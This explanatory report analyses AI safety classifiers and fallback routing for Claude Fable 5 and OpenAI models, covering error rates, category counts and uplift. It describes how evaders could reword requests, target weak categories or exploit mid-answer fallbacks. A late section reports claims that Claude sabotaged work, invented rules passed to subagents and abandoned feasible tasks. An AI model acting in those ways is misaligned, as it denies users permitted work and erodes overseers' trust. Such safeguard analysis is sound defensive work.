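The developer can also use the cost rule to decide when the stricter limit is worthwhile. A harmful request is about 0.27 times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly 1.67, and about 0.013 times as likely to score exactly 0.91. When harm is rare, lowering the threshold from 1.67 to 0.91 therefore makes a request at the threshold about 21 times less likely to be harmful. The rule justifies this only if a miss has become about 21 times as bad relative to a false positive. A model that is only twice as dangerous would justify a much smaller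 change.

### When harmful requests are rare

The calculation so far has treated harmless and harmful requests separately, without accounting for how much more common harmless ones are. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. Its separation is about 5.4, much better than that of the classifier in the table.

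Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so about 99% of the roughly 10,100 flagged requests are harmless. The developer would have to reduce the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 for even half of the flags to be correct.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and the result depends on what counts as harmful. If that includes all professional exploit development, far more flags will be correct, but many will still affect honest people. In either case, a flag is weak evidence of bad intent. It may justify giving someone a weaker model for one answer, but it would be a poor reason to ban them.

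Rarity also affects how a developer should read the classifier's score. Suppose half the training examples are harmful, and the classifier gives a request a 50% chance of being harmful. That score is no evidence either way, so if 1 in 100,000 requests in real traffic is harmful, the true chance for this request is also about 1 in 100,000. The p in the cost rule is the probability in real traffic, so the developer has to correct the score before using it as p.

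### The record from June to November 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. thezvi describes safeguards that fire on about 5% of a user's queries. This is a different measure, because one session can contain many queries. If every session had ten queries and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would equal 0.5% of queries.

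The launch figure counts correct flags as well as false positives, so it isn't a false positive rate. Its closeness to the 4.7% in the worked example is a coincidence. It is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed. A web developer might never have seen one, while a biologist could hardly use the model at work. At the end of June, a patch from Anthropic caused more false positives in routine coding.

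The first big reduction in fallbacks came in biology. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

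Before Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, users reported that harmless requests triggered them and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). One observer joked that the model still refused to answer basic questions about human reproduction.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and repeated the 85% figure for biology. The 85% presumably referred to the August improvement, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model's abilities had increased, as the cost rule would suggest. It still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's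 launch, but more blocks than on Opus 5.

The latest reduction came with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If other categories were negligible, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. If the August and November figures for biology are comparable, biology fallbacks are now about 91% below their level at launch (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09).

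Some requests for defensive work still fall back. The French technology journalist Samuel Le Goff describes an independent evaluation in which a request about a plan to make an application harder to attack went to Opus 4.8. He also points out that the 55% comes from Anthropic's own tests and isn't the chance that a particular user's request will fall back.

Anthropic's August post gave the 85% figure without a miss rate. It said only that the company had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Help Net Security's account of Fable 5.2 includes the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before, but no miss rate. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) doesn't give one either. Anthropic usually publishes such results in its system cards. The card for Fable 5.1 has separate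 sections on how well the safeguards cover harmful cyber requests and how they withstand attack.

### More accurate or more lenient

Without a miss rate, readers can't tell whether a fall in blocks came from a better classifier or a higher threshold. The classifier from the table that misses 0.1% of harmful requests flags 18% of harmless ones, and an 85% reduction would bring that 18% down to 2.7%. The developer could achieve this with a better classifier, by increasing the separation from 4 to about 5, and misses would stay at 0.1%. It could also keep the old classifier and raise the threshold from 0.91 to 1.92. Users would see the same improvement, but misses would rise to 1.9%, or 19 times as many.

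A 55% reduction in false positives is less demanding. Starting from 1% misses and 4.7% false positives, the developer could achieve it while keeping misses at 1% by increasing the separation from 4 to about 4.4. If it raised the threshold instead, misses would rise to about 2.4%. These numbers come from the simple model, not Fable, but they suggest that Anthropic could have achieved the November result with a fairly modest improvement to its classifiers.

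The total number of blocks can't show whether the classifier is missing more harmful requests, because those requests make up such a small part of the total. In the example with 10 million requests, a 55% fall would reduce the flags from about 10,100 to about 4,500. If the classifier had also begun to miss half of the harmful requests, about 50 of those 4,500 flags would disappear, which is too small a change to detect from the total.

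A developer can also reduce blocks by changing what it restricts, which probably explains much of the August result. A classifier trained to flag almost all of biology, as Fable 5's was at launch, will flag a question about cholesterol however accurate it is. Once the constitution listed such questions as allowed, the classifier could let them through without making difficult distinctions. Anthropic says both that the classifier now recognises subtler differences and that it moved the boundary towards the restricted side. A developer can make the easy part of this gain only once. Further progress has to come from separating requests that are much more alike, which may be why biology blocks fell by 40% in November and not by another 85%.

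Anthropic also changed the cyber rules. It had designed Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't easily find, but Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Each such request that used to fall back and now gets an answer reduces the number of blocks, even if the classifier is no more accurate.

The people using the model may have changed too. Organisations that do security or biology research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic recently expanded both programmes that vet them. If the users who trigger most blocks move to Mythos, or learn to take their questions elsewhere, Fable will block fewer requests even if the classifier stays the same. This could have affected the November figure unless Anthropic tested both versions on the same requests.

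There is some reason to think Fable 5.2's classifiers improved. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's tests, according to Mediasat. On the company's other evaluations, its cyber ability was roughly level with Opus 5.5's. The danger of a miss may therefore have grown only a little since September, but it is unlikely to have shrunk, so Anthropic's own reasoning would not support a more lenient threshold. But customers were complaining about blocks, which gave the company a motive to loosen the threshold anyway. More accurate classifiers could plausibly explain the November result, but the main evidence for them is Anthropic's assurance about robustness.

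A convincing comparison would measure the old and new classifiers on the same harmless and harmful requests and report both error rates. Anthropic published both rates for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025.

Outsiders can measure false positives fairly easily. The project *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this by giving Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, with Opus 4.8 as a control. Its author warns that the results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Measuring misses is harder because it takes a set of truly harmful requests and experts who can judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Few people outside the AI companies and government testing bodies have both.

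## What happens to errors when more kinds of request are covered

Suppose a developer runs n classifiers, one for each restricted category, and classifier i wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless requests. A harmless request reaches the powerful model only if none of them flags it. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests that at least one of them flags is:

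F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ)

If the classifier for each category wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, three classifiers together flag 1.5%, ten flag 4.9% and thirty flag 14%. Few people would notice the safeguard with three categories, but with thirty it would interrupt one harmless request in seven, even though no single classifier had become worse.

Classifiers for neighbouring subjects don't err independently. A toxicologist's harmless question may trigger a biology classifier and a chemistry classifier together, and the second flag costs the user nothing extra. If all the classifiers flagged the same harmless requests, the total would equal the largest single rate. If they never flagged the same one, it would equal the sum. The true total lies somewhere between:

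max fᵢ ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

With ten categories at 0.5% each, the total error rate is between 0.5% and 5%. Independent errors would give 4.9%, which is close to the worst case. Adding a chemistry classifier to a biology classifier may raise the total only a little, while adding one for chip design would raise it by nearly its full error rate.

To keep the total at F, each of n equally accurate and independent classifiers needs a false positive rate of:

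f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n) ≈ F/n

To keep the combined false-positive rate at 1.5%, each category's rate would have to fall to 0.15% with ten categories and 0.05% with thirty. In the bell-curve model used earlier to set the threshold, a classifier with 0.5% false positives and 1% misses has a separation of 4.9 standard deviations. Reaching 0.05% false positives with the same misses would require a separation of 5.6. If the developer raised the thresholds to reach 0.05% without improving the classifiers, misses would rise from 1% to about 5% in every category.

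### Long sessions

The chance of a false flag also grows with the length of a task. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task on its own, may go through hundreds of exchanges, and the classifiers check each one. If each exchange has a chance q of a false flag, the chance of at least one in m exchanges is 1 − (1 − q)^m. At 0.1% per exchange, that chance is 4.9% over 50 exchanges and 39% over 500. Ten independent classifiers at 0.1% each would reach 39% after only 50 exchanges, because they would also make 500 checks.

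Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If every session had 50 exchanges, at most about 0.1% of exchanges would trigger a fallback, including those flagged correctly. At that rate, a user whose sessions were ten times as long would see a fallback in up to 40% of them.

Flags within a session aren't independent either. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a harmless file that looks suspicious can trigger the classifier repeatedly. False flags then affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but the stronger model may become almost unusable in those sessions.

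A single flag also affects more exchanges in a long session, because the conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back. If an agent runs unattended for 500 exchanges with a flag rate of 0.1% per exchange, and nobody switches back, the fallback model would handle about 21% of all exchanges on average. For 50 exchanges, the share would be 2.5%.

### Why misses behave differently

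Someone who wants to make a particular toxin has to get past the classifier for that subject, and adding a cybersecurity classifier doesn't change how hard that is. Where two categories overlap, the second classifier can catch requests that the first one misses. If one classifier misses 5% of a certain kind of request and the other misses 20%, and their errors are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both.

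A criminal who only wants money can choose among many kinds of request, such as help with ransomware, a fake shop or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Suppose ten classifiers each cover one subject, and nine miss 1% of such requests while the tenth misses 20%. The average miss rate is 2.9%, but a criminal who tries all ten subjects will find the weak one and get a fifth of those requests answered. Improving the other nine classifiers would not prevent this. Even if all ten missed only 1%, a criminal who made one attempt in each subject would have a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

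Some attacks require several restricted steps. An extortionist may need to break into a network and then write the program that encrypts its files. If the classifiers miss 20% of requests for the first step and 1% for the second, an extortionist who asks once for each step would get help with both only 0.2% of the time. The stronger classifier then protects against the whole attack, unless the extortionist can get the encryption program from another tool.

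A harm that nobody listed has no classifier, so the safeguard misses every request for it and only the guarded model's own refusals remain. In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic names several activities outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, including fraud without malware, wallet theft, web scraping and cheating in games. Separate classifiers block some of these, and the company doesn't consider others harmful. Adding a category can greatly reduce misses in one subject while causing a few more false positives in every subject. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the harm, as it does when a developer sets a classifier's threshold.

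### The categories in use

Anthropic restricts cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier language models, though not on every model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives examples for Opus 5.5:

| Category | Requests that may trigger the classifier | Related requests that remain allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing exploits; scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities; penetration testing | Secure coding; scanning source code for vulnerabilities | Fallback to Opus 4.8 |
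| Biology | Dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design | Lab results, symptoms, coursework | Fallback to Opus 5 |
| Frontier language models | Writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, for certain accelerators | Most AI research and general coding | Fallback to Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word | Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | Block, with no fallback |

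The new classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 include some for chemistry and biology. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, they add to an older set, used on all of the company's recent frontier models, that blocks harmful chemical and biological requests outright. A question about a pathogen can therefore be checked by two sets of classifiers with different boundaries.

In September 2026, Anthropic said its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, which leaves cybersecurity with the highest. It published no figures with this ranking, but it uses the ranking to decide which blocked requests to charge for. If a classifier in one of those three categories blocks a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges the user, which it says is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't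 charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where more of them would affect honest users.

The ranking was probably different in June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and was downgraded to Opus. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

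If one category has a much higher false-positive rate than the others, the number of categories matters less than the formula with equal rates suggests. For example, if a cyber classifier flags 0.5% of harmless requests and three other classifiers flag 0.05% each, together they flag about 0.65%. Removing the three others would lower that total by about 0.15 percentage points, while halving the cyber rate would lower it by about 0.25.

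### Where the cyber classifiers draw their lines

The prohibited group in Anthropic's four-level scheme includes tampering with power or water systems, spreading malware and attacking the systems that direct internet traffic. Anthropic also prohibits some things that defenders regularly do, such as getting past antivirus software or moving data out of a network, because they are common in real attacks.

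High-risk dual use covers work that imitates an attack, such as breaking into a system, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. Whether it is legitimate depends on who does it and with what authorisation, so Anthropic planned to block the whole group on Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it had reason to trust. Fable 5 also blocks prohibited uses, so the distinction between the two groups makes little difference to ordinary users and matters mainly for deciding what vetted users might be allowed to do later.

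Fable's users are more likely to notice the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use, which depends partly on uplift. Fable 5's original rule restricted only searches for vulnerabilities that other models couldn't easily find. That makes sense as a policy but is hard for a classifier to apply. The classifier can't tell from a request to check some code how well hidden the flaws are, and the correct label changes whenever another company releases a better model.

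The rule on Opus 5.5 is easier to apply because it allows scanning of source code and restricts scanning of compiled programs, and a classifier can detect which one a user has supplied. The distinction also favours defenders, who usually have the source code of their own software. It is still rough, since anyone can read the source code of an open-source program and look for ways to attack it.

Benign and prohibited requests can share nearly all their words, even though they are at opposite ends of Anthropic's scale. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. Both requests may include the same code and differ in what the user wants done with it. This similarity may be one reason cybersecurity has more false positives than the other categories.

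### One classifier or many

The n in the formula is the number of separate decisions, which can be larger than the number of named categories. Anthropic's list for cybersecurity alone has nine kinds of prohibited use and nine kinds of high-risk dual use. Eighteen independent classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would together flag 8.6% of harmless requests. A developer could instead train one classifier on all eighteen kinds and set its threshold so that it flags 0.5% in total. The formula would no longer apply, but the classifier would have to recognise more kinds of harm with the same allowance for false positives, so it would miss more harmful requests unless it were also more capable.

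Running thirty separate classifiers on each request would take about thirty times as much compute as running one large classifier. The difference almost disappears with activation probes, because each new probe is just another set of weights applied to activations the guarded model has already produced.

Separate classifiers let the developer set a threshold for each harm, retrain one category without affecting the others, and loosen the restrictions in one category for vetted users. Anthropic's system must at least produce a separate result for each category, because the fallback model and the bill both depend on which category was triggered. One classifier with several outputs could also produce separate results, but retraining it for a new subject might change its behaviour on the old ones.

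There is some evidence of that risk. *Poly-Guard* (2025) evaluates 19 guard models (safety classifiers that developers can add to other systems) on content from eight domains. Different guard models did well in different domains. A model that handled one part of social media well, such as private messages, tended to handle other parts well too. Newer versions within a series covered a broader range of risks but weren't always better at the common ones. The versions may have differed in other ways, so broader coverage isn't necessarily the cause.

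A guard model can also take its policies as a written list at the time of use, which would make it very easy to add or remove a category. *LPG* (2026) tested whether such models follow the list by taking examples that broke a rule and deleting only that rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in 36%. With the entire list deleted, the models mostly called everything safe. They therefore used the list to some extent, but often failed to connect a verdict to the particular rule behind it. A developer who deleted a rule to lift a restriction could find that the model still blocked many of the requests the rule had covered.

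*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which deals with images, finds that some risk categories are harder than others. Privacy, regulated goods, brand safety and text inside images all require a model to pick out finer details. This is another reason to doubt calculations that give every category the same error rate.

These results come from different models and subjects, so they don't isolate the effect of adding policies. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on three, ten and thirty policies, and measure both kinds of error on the original three each time.

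### The hidden category

Anthropic's restriction on frontier model development initially had no fallback and gave users no notice. Page 13 of the Fable 5 system card, published on 9 June 2026, described measures that would make Claude less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines and designing AI chips. Under the original wording, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) preserved, Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic might alter the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or use a version with slightly retrained parameters.

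Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the measures would affect at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent much more, which would lower the share, but the burden on them could still have been heavy.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction in its system card. It feared speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. One heading in the card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that commercial interests were at least part of the reason.

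Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limits would hurt people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

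Other critics worried about measurement. Understanding AI explains that academic researchers can't trust benchmarks of a model that may secretly perform worse on some questions. False positives would also have been harder to detect under the hidden system. When Fable visibly falls back by mistake, the user can see the error and report it, but a hidden false positive would have looked like an ordinary poor answer, and the user might have acted on it.

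Anthropic backed down late Wednesday evening, one day after the launch. It replaced the hidden measures with a classifier that sends such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, and it corrected the system card on 11 June. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic can legitimately restrict this work, even for partly competitive reasons, and that the secrecy was the serious mistake.

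The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers. A visible safeguard may need a broader filter because people trying to evade it can see which wording triggered a notice and keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To stop them, the developer has to flag more of the harmless requests that resemble the restricted one. If the safeguard is hidden, evaders don't get this feedback, but honest users also can't see when it has made a mistake, so they can't correct it.

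### The dispute of November 2026

The issue came up again in November, when users accused Claude of deliberately ruining their work. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude sabotaged AI research at several stages. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* reports that he had built a tool called DoNotSabotage to pass such tasks to other companies' models. Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper.AI, said Claude had quietly written rules into his code that made it ignore some of his users' preferences. He thought Claude had invented its own ethical rules and passed them on to the agents working under it. The complaints covered a range of uses, not just AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

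Edwin Arbus, replying for Anthropic, said the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed "overcaution" for some of the complaints. He said that during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses things it could do. Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5. Kozloski's account of invented rules fits this explanation fairly well. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, argued that screenshots and isolated conversations couldn't prove an intention to sabotage.

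In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). In programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Later tests showed that better instructions and changes to the software around the agent could reduce these early stops. The figures support users' complaint that Claude abandons work more often than before, but they don't measure intent.

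Anthropic deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's skills during training, including optimising kernels and improving the design of language models. KultureGeek reports that Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 on such tasks. Anthropic says it announced these limits openly, and that they don't secretly change answers after release or affect ordinary programming or traditional machine-learning research.

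A limit that Anthropic trains into a model adds no false positives to the total F, because no classifier has to recognise the request. But it produces no notice when it affects work it was meant to spare. A researcher whose experiment stops halfway may have run into the trained limit, Claude's overcaution or an ordinary error, and a count of classifier blocks would include none of these. Arbus asked affected users to send Anthropic their session identifiers so the company could look for the cause in each case.

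## What a flagged request receives instead

When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic usually has a weaker model answer it. OpenAI started the same way in February 2026 but has since relied more on delays, refusals and limits on accounts. The developer's choice of response determines how much help an attacker can get from a request the classifier catches, and how much an honest user loses when the flag is a mistake.

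### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Example | What an honest user gets | The most an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a weaker model | Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's apps | A possibly worse answer | The weaker model's help |
| Refusal | Fable 5.1 through the API, unless the programmer sets up a fallback | No answer | Nothing |
| Pause | Fable 5.1 with automatic switching turned off | A chance to edit the request or choose a weaker model | Another try at the strong model |
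| Delay for another check | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | The strong model's answer, if the check clears it | The strong model's help, if the check misses the request |
| Temporary loss of access | OpenAI's cyber models through the API | No answers for a period | Nothing through that account |

When Anthropic's API refuses a request, it returns HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success, along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished answer.

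The pause suits someone whose harmless request was flagged because of its wording. Anthropic lets the user edit the message and retry it on Fable, or send it unchanged to a weaker model. An attacker can use the pause to try another wording, but they could do the same after a visible fallback.

OpenAI introduced the delay with GPT-5.6. The user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, and the answer appears once an automated check clears it. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". The user may also get the option to retry on Luna, a faster and less capable version of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI says this control will never switch models silently. Unlike a fallback, a delay can still give an honest user the strong model's full answer. Its safety depends on the check, because a harmful request that passes gets the full answer too.

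An account that sends many risky-looking requests may face these checks on everything it sends to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The restriction is temporary, but new risky activity extends it.

OpenAI can also suspend API access to models that it rates High or Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period and an appeal for customers who need access back sooner. If a company gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access.

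### How OpenAI's rerouting worked

In December 2025, before OpenAI had a model that needed such measures, Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reported the company's plan to block risky requests or redirect them to weaker models. The success rate in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems, had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

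OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, with GPT-5.2 as its fallback. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

When a classifier flagged a single request, GPT-5.2 answered it. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything the account sent, according to software developer Daniel Vaughan's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). The rerouting lasted until the restriction expired or the user joined OpenAI's trusted-access scheme.

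Rerouting whole accounts can greatly reduce the number of harmful requests the strong model answers. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful requests and an attacker sends 100 of them. If OpenAI reroutes only flagged requests, the strong model answers about 20. If it reroutes the whole account after three flags, the strong model answers fewer than one on average before the third flag, and none afterwards. The attacker would then need another account to reach the strong model.

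This protection also affects honest users. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, an honest user would collect three flags after about 3,000 requests on average, unless old flags expired. All of that user's work would then go to the weaker model. OpenAI acknowledged that trusted access would not suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. GPT-5.6 still has account-level measures, but they add a check to each request instead of replacing the model.

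At first, OpenAI could reroute users without their knowledge. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a subscriber reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The subscriber's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. The rerouting later happened again, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user complained of false alarms and quoted the company's plan to add notices to all its Codex products.

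That month, a fault in OpenAI's system also wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards, and those users didn't have to do anything to regain access to the model. The logs in the Hacker News thread can't show whether this fault or the classifier itself caused the switch. A test of the classifier alone wouldn't reveal such a fault, so users can experience a higher false positive rate than a developer measures.

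False positives continued after the fault. Vaughan lists reports from programmers working on login code, network protocols and browser cookies. In April, one programmer was flagged while reorganising the user interface of their own program, a task that involved no security work. Vaughan adds that GPT-5.2 refuses more security-related requests than the newer models, so a security tester might lose access to the stronger model and then be refused by the weaker one.

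OpenAI's newest models depend less on rerouting. GPT-6 Astra refuses some cyber tasks, and its safeguards can pause or stop others. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected customers. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of breaking into a remote system through a known flaw, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In describing this model's API safeguards, OpenAI mentions errors and suspensions but no fallback. The company now relies more on limiting which models each user can access and less on screening individual requests.

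### What routing guarantees

When the classifier flags a request before the strong model starts to answer, the requester gets at most the fallback model's help. This stays true no matter how capable the strong model becomes, which is the best reason to think that routing can scale.

This guarantee has two gaps. If the classifier fires halfway through an answer, the text the strong model has already written remains. The fallback model also continues the same conversation, so it can use the strong model's earlier replies. An attacker could have Fable plan a project in harmless-looking terms and leave the flagged step to Opus, and the result might be better than Opus could produce alone.

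Leaving those gaps aside, let m be the miss rate and U the uplift from each model. The expected risk per harmful request is:

m × U_strong + (1 − m) × U_fallback

Suppose the strong model's uplift is 100 units, the fallback model's is 5, and the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests. The risk is then:

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5 = 2 + 4.9 = 6.9

If a classifier misses 2% of dangerous requests and the fallback model provides 5% of the stronger model's uplift, the safeguard reduces the risk from 100 to 6.9. About 70% of the remaining risk comes from requests that the classifier caught, so the developer should look at the fallback model before trying to improve the classifier. Halving the miss rate would reduce the risk only to 5.95, while halving the fallback model's uplift would reduce it to 4.45. Refusing every flagged request would reduce it to 2.

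Refusal has less of an advantage if attackers can use the fallback model directly. Opus 4.8 was already available to the public when Anthropic made it Fable's fallback, so an attacker whose request Fable refused could have sent it to Opus instead. Anthropic had already accepted most of that risk when it released Opus. The 4.9 units are therefore mainly a reason to ask whether Anthropic should sell the fallback model with its current safeguards.

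The fallback model's uplift also depends on who is using it. In a post about GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from the same generation as OpenAI's fallback, OpenAI describes a researcher who used Codex to study React2Shell, a known flaw in web software. The model could not find the flaw from its patch, even after many attempts. When the researcher guided it through setting up a test system and feeding in malformed data, it found unexpected behaviour worth investigating. A beginner might have stopped at the first failure. A single value of U_fallback does not capture this difference, and a developer worried about skilled attackers should use a higher one.

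### How fallback models age

A developer can use a model as the last fallback for a subject only if the developer is willing to let that model answer requests on it. Anthropic's newer Opus models increasingly don't meet this condition. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, but Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November. Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers that fall back to Opus 4.8, so many of these requests would have ended up with the older model even if Fable had sent them to Opus 5 first.

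Opus 5.5 would be an even less suitable fallback for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that in an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%. Sending flagged requests to Opus 5.5 without safeguards would therefore leave users with most of Mythos's ability to find such flaws. The test doesn't measure how well either model can turn a flaw into an attack, where the difference may be larger.

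Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and now go to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 better at biology, but not dangerous enough at long research tasks to need stricter safeguards than Opus 4.8. The change gives honest biologists better answers when Fable falls back, but it also gives a little more help to anyone with bad intentions.

The same upgrade may not be possible next time, because Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, and the requests they flag fall back to Opus 5. Unless Anthropic changes its assessment, Opus 5 will remain the biology fallback while the models above it improve. Cybersecurity reached this point one generation earlier.

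### Uplift against a moving baseline

A fallback model that is too risky today may become acceptable later without changing, because the uplift it gives depends on what else is available. For example, help with finding Log4Shell stopped giving any uplift once every scanner could detect it. Anthropic applies this reasoning to what it blocks, and wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that many widely available models can find, so that defenders can fix them.

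Let A be a model's ability at a harmful task and B the ability of the best tool that an attacker could use instead. The uplift is:

U = A − B, or zero if B is larger

Suppose B rises by 5 units in the earlier example. The strong model's uplift falls from 100 to 95, and the fallback model's falls from 5 to zero. The risk per harmful request is now 0.02 × 95 = 1.9, down from 6.9. A small improvement in public tools has eliminated the fallback model's contribution to the risk but barely changed the danger of a missed request. The developer could then switch to a fallback model that is 5 units better without giving an attacker more uplift from a flagged request than before B rose.

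Open-weight models matter most to this baseline. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, they would match the cyber skills of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, between June and September 2026, and those of Opus 5 between November 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic could then consider Opus 5 as a cyber fallback.

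If the lag held steady, a developer could always use a fallback model about four to seven months older than its best one. A longer lag would require an older fallback, and a shorter one would give the developer less reason to restrict the strong model at all. These dates are rough, because a model can catch up at finding flaws and still be behind at exploiting them. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show when Opus 5.5 might become an acceptable fallback for biology.

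If a free model can already help someone attack a hospital's computers, the same help from Fable adds no uplift. Blocking it won't prevent the attack, but it will make Fable less useful to the people defending the hospital. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch's reporting that some security researchers have a similar complaint about OpenAI. They say its limits on Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of its trusted-access scheme, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

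### If no useful fallback is safe

If capabilities improve so quickly that every model customers would pay for gives dangerous uplift in some subject, the developer could keep an old model running just for flagged requests. This would preserve the guarantee, but the developer would have to maintain a model few people chose, and its answers would look worse beside each new release.

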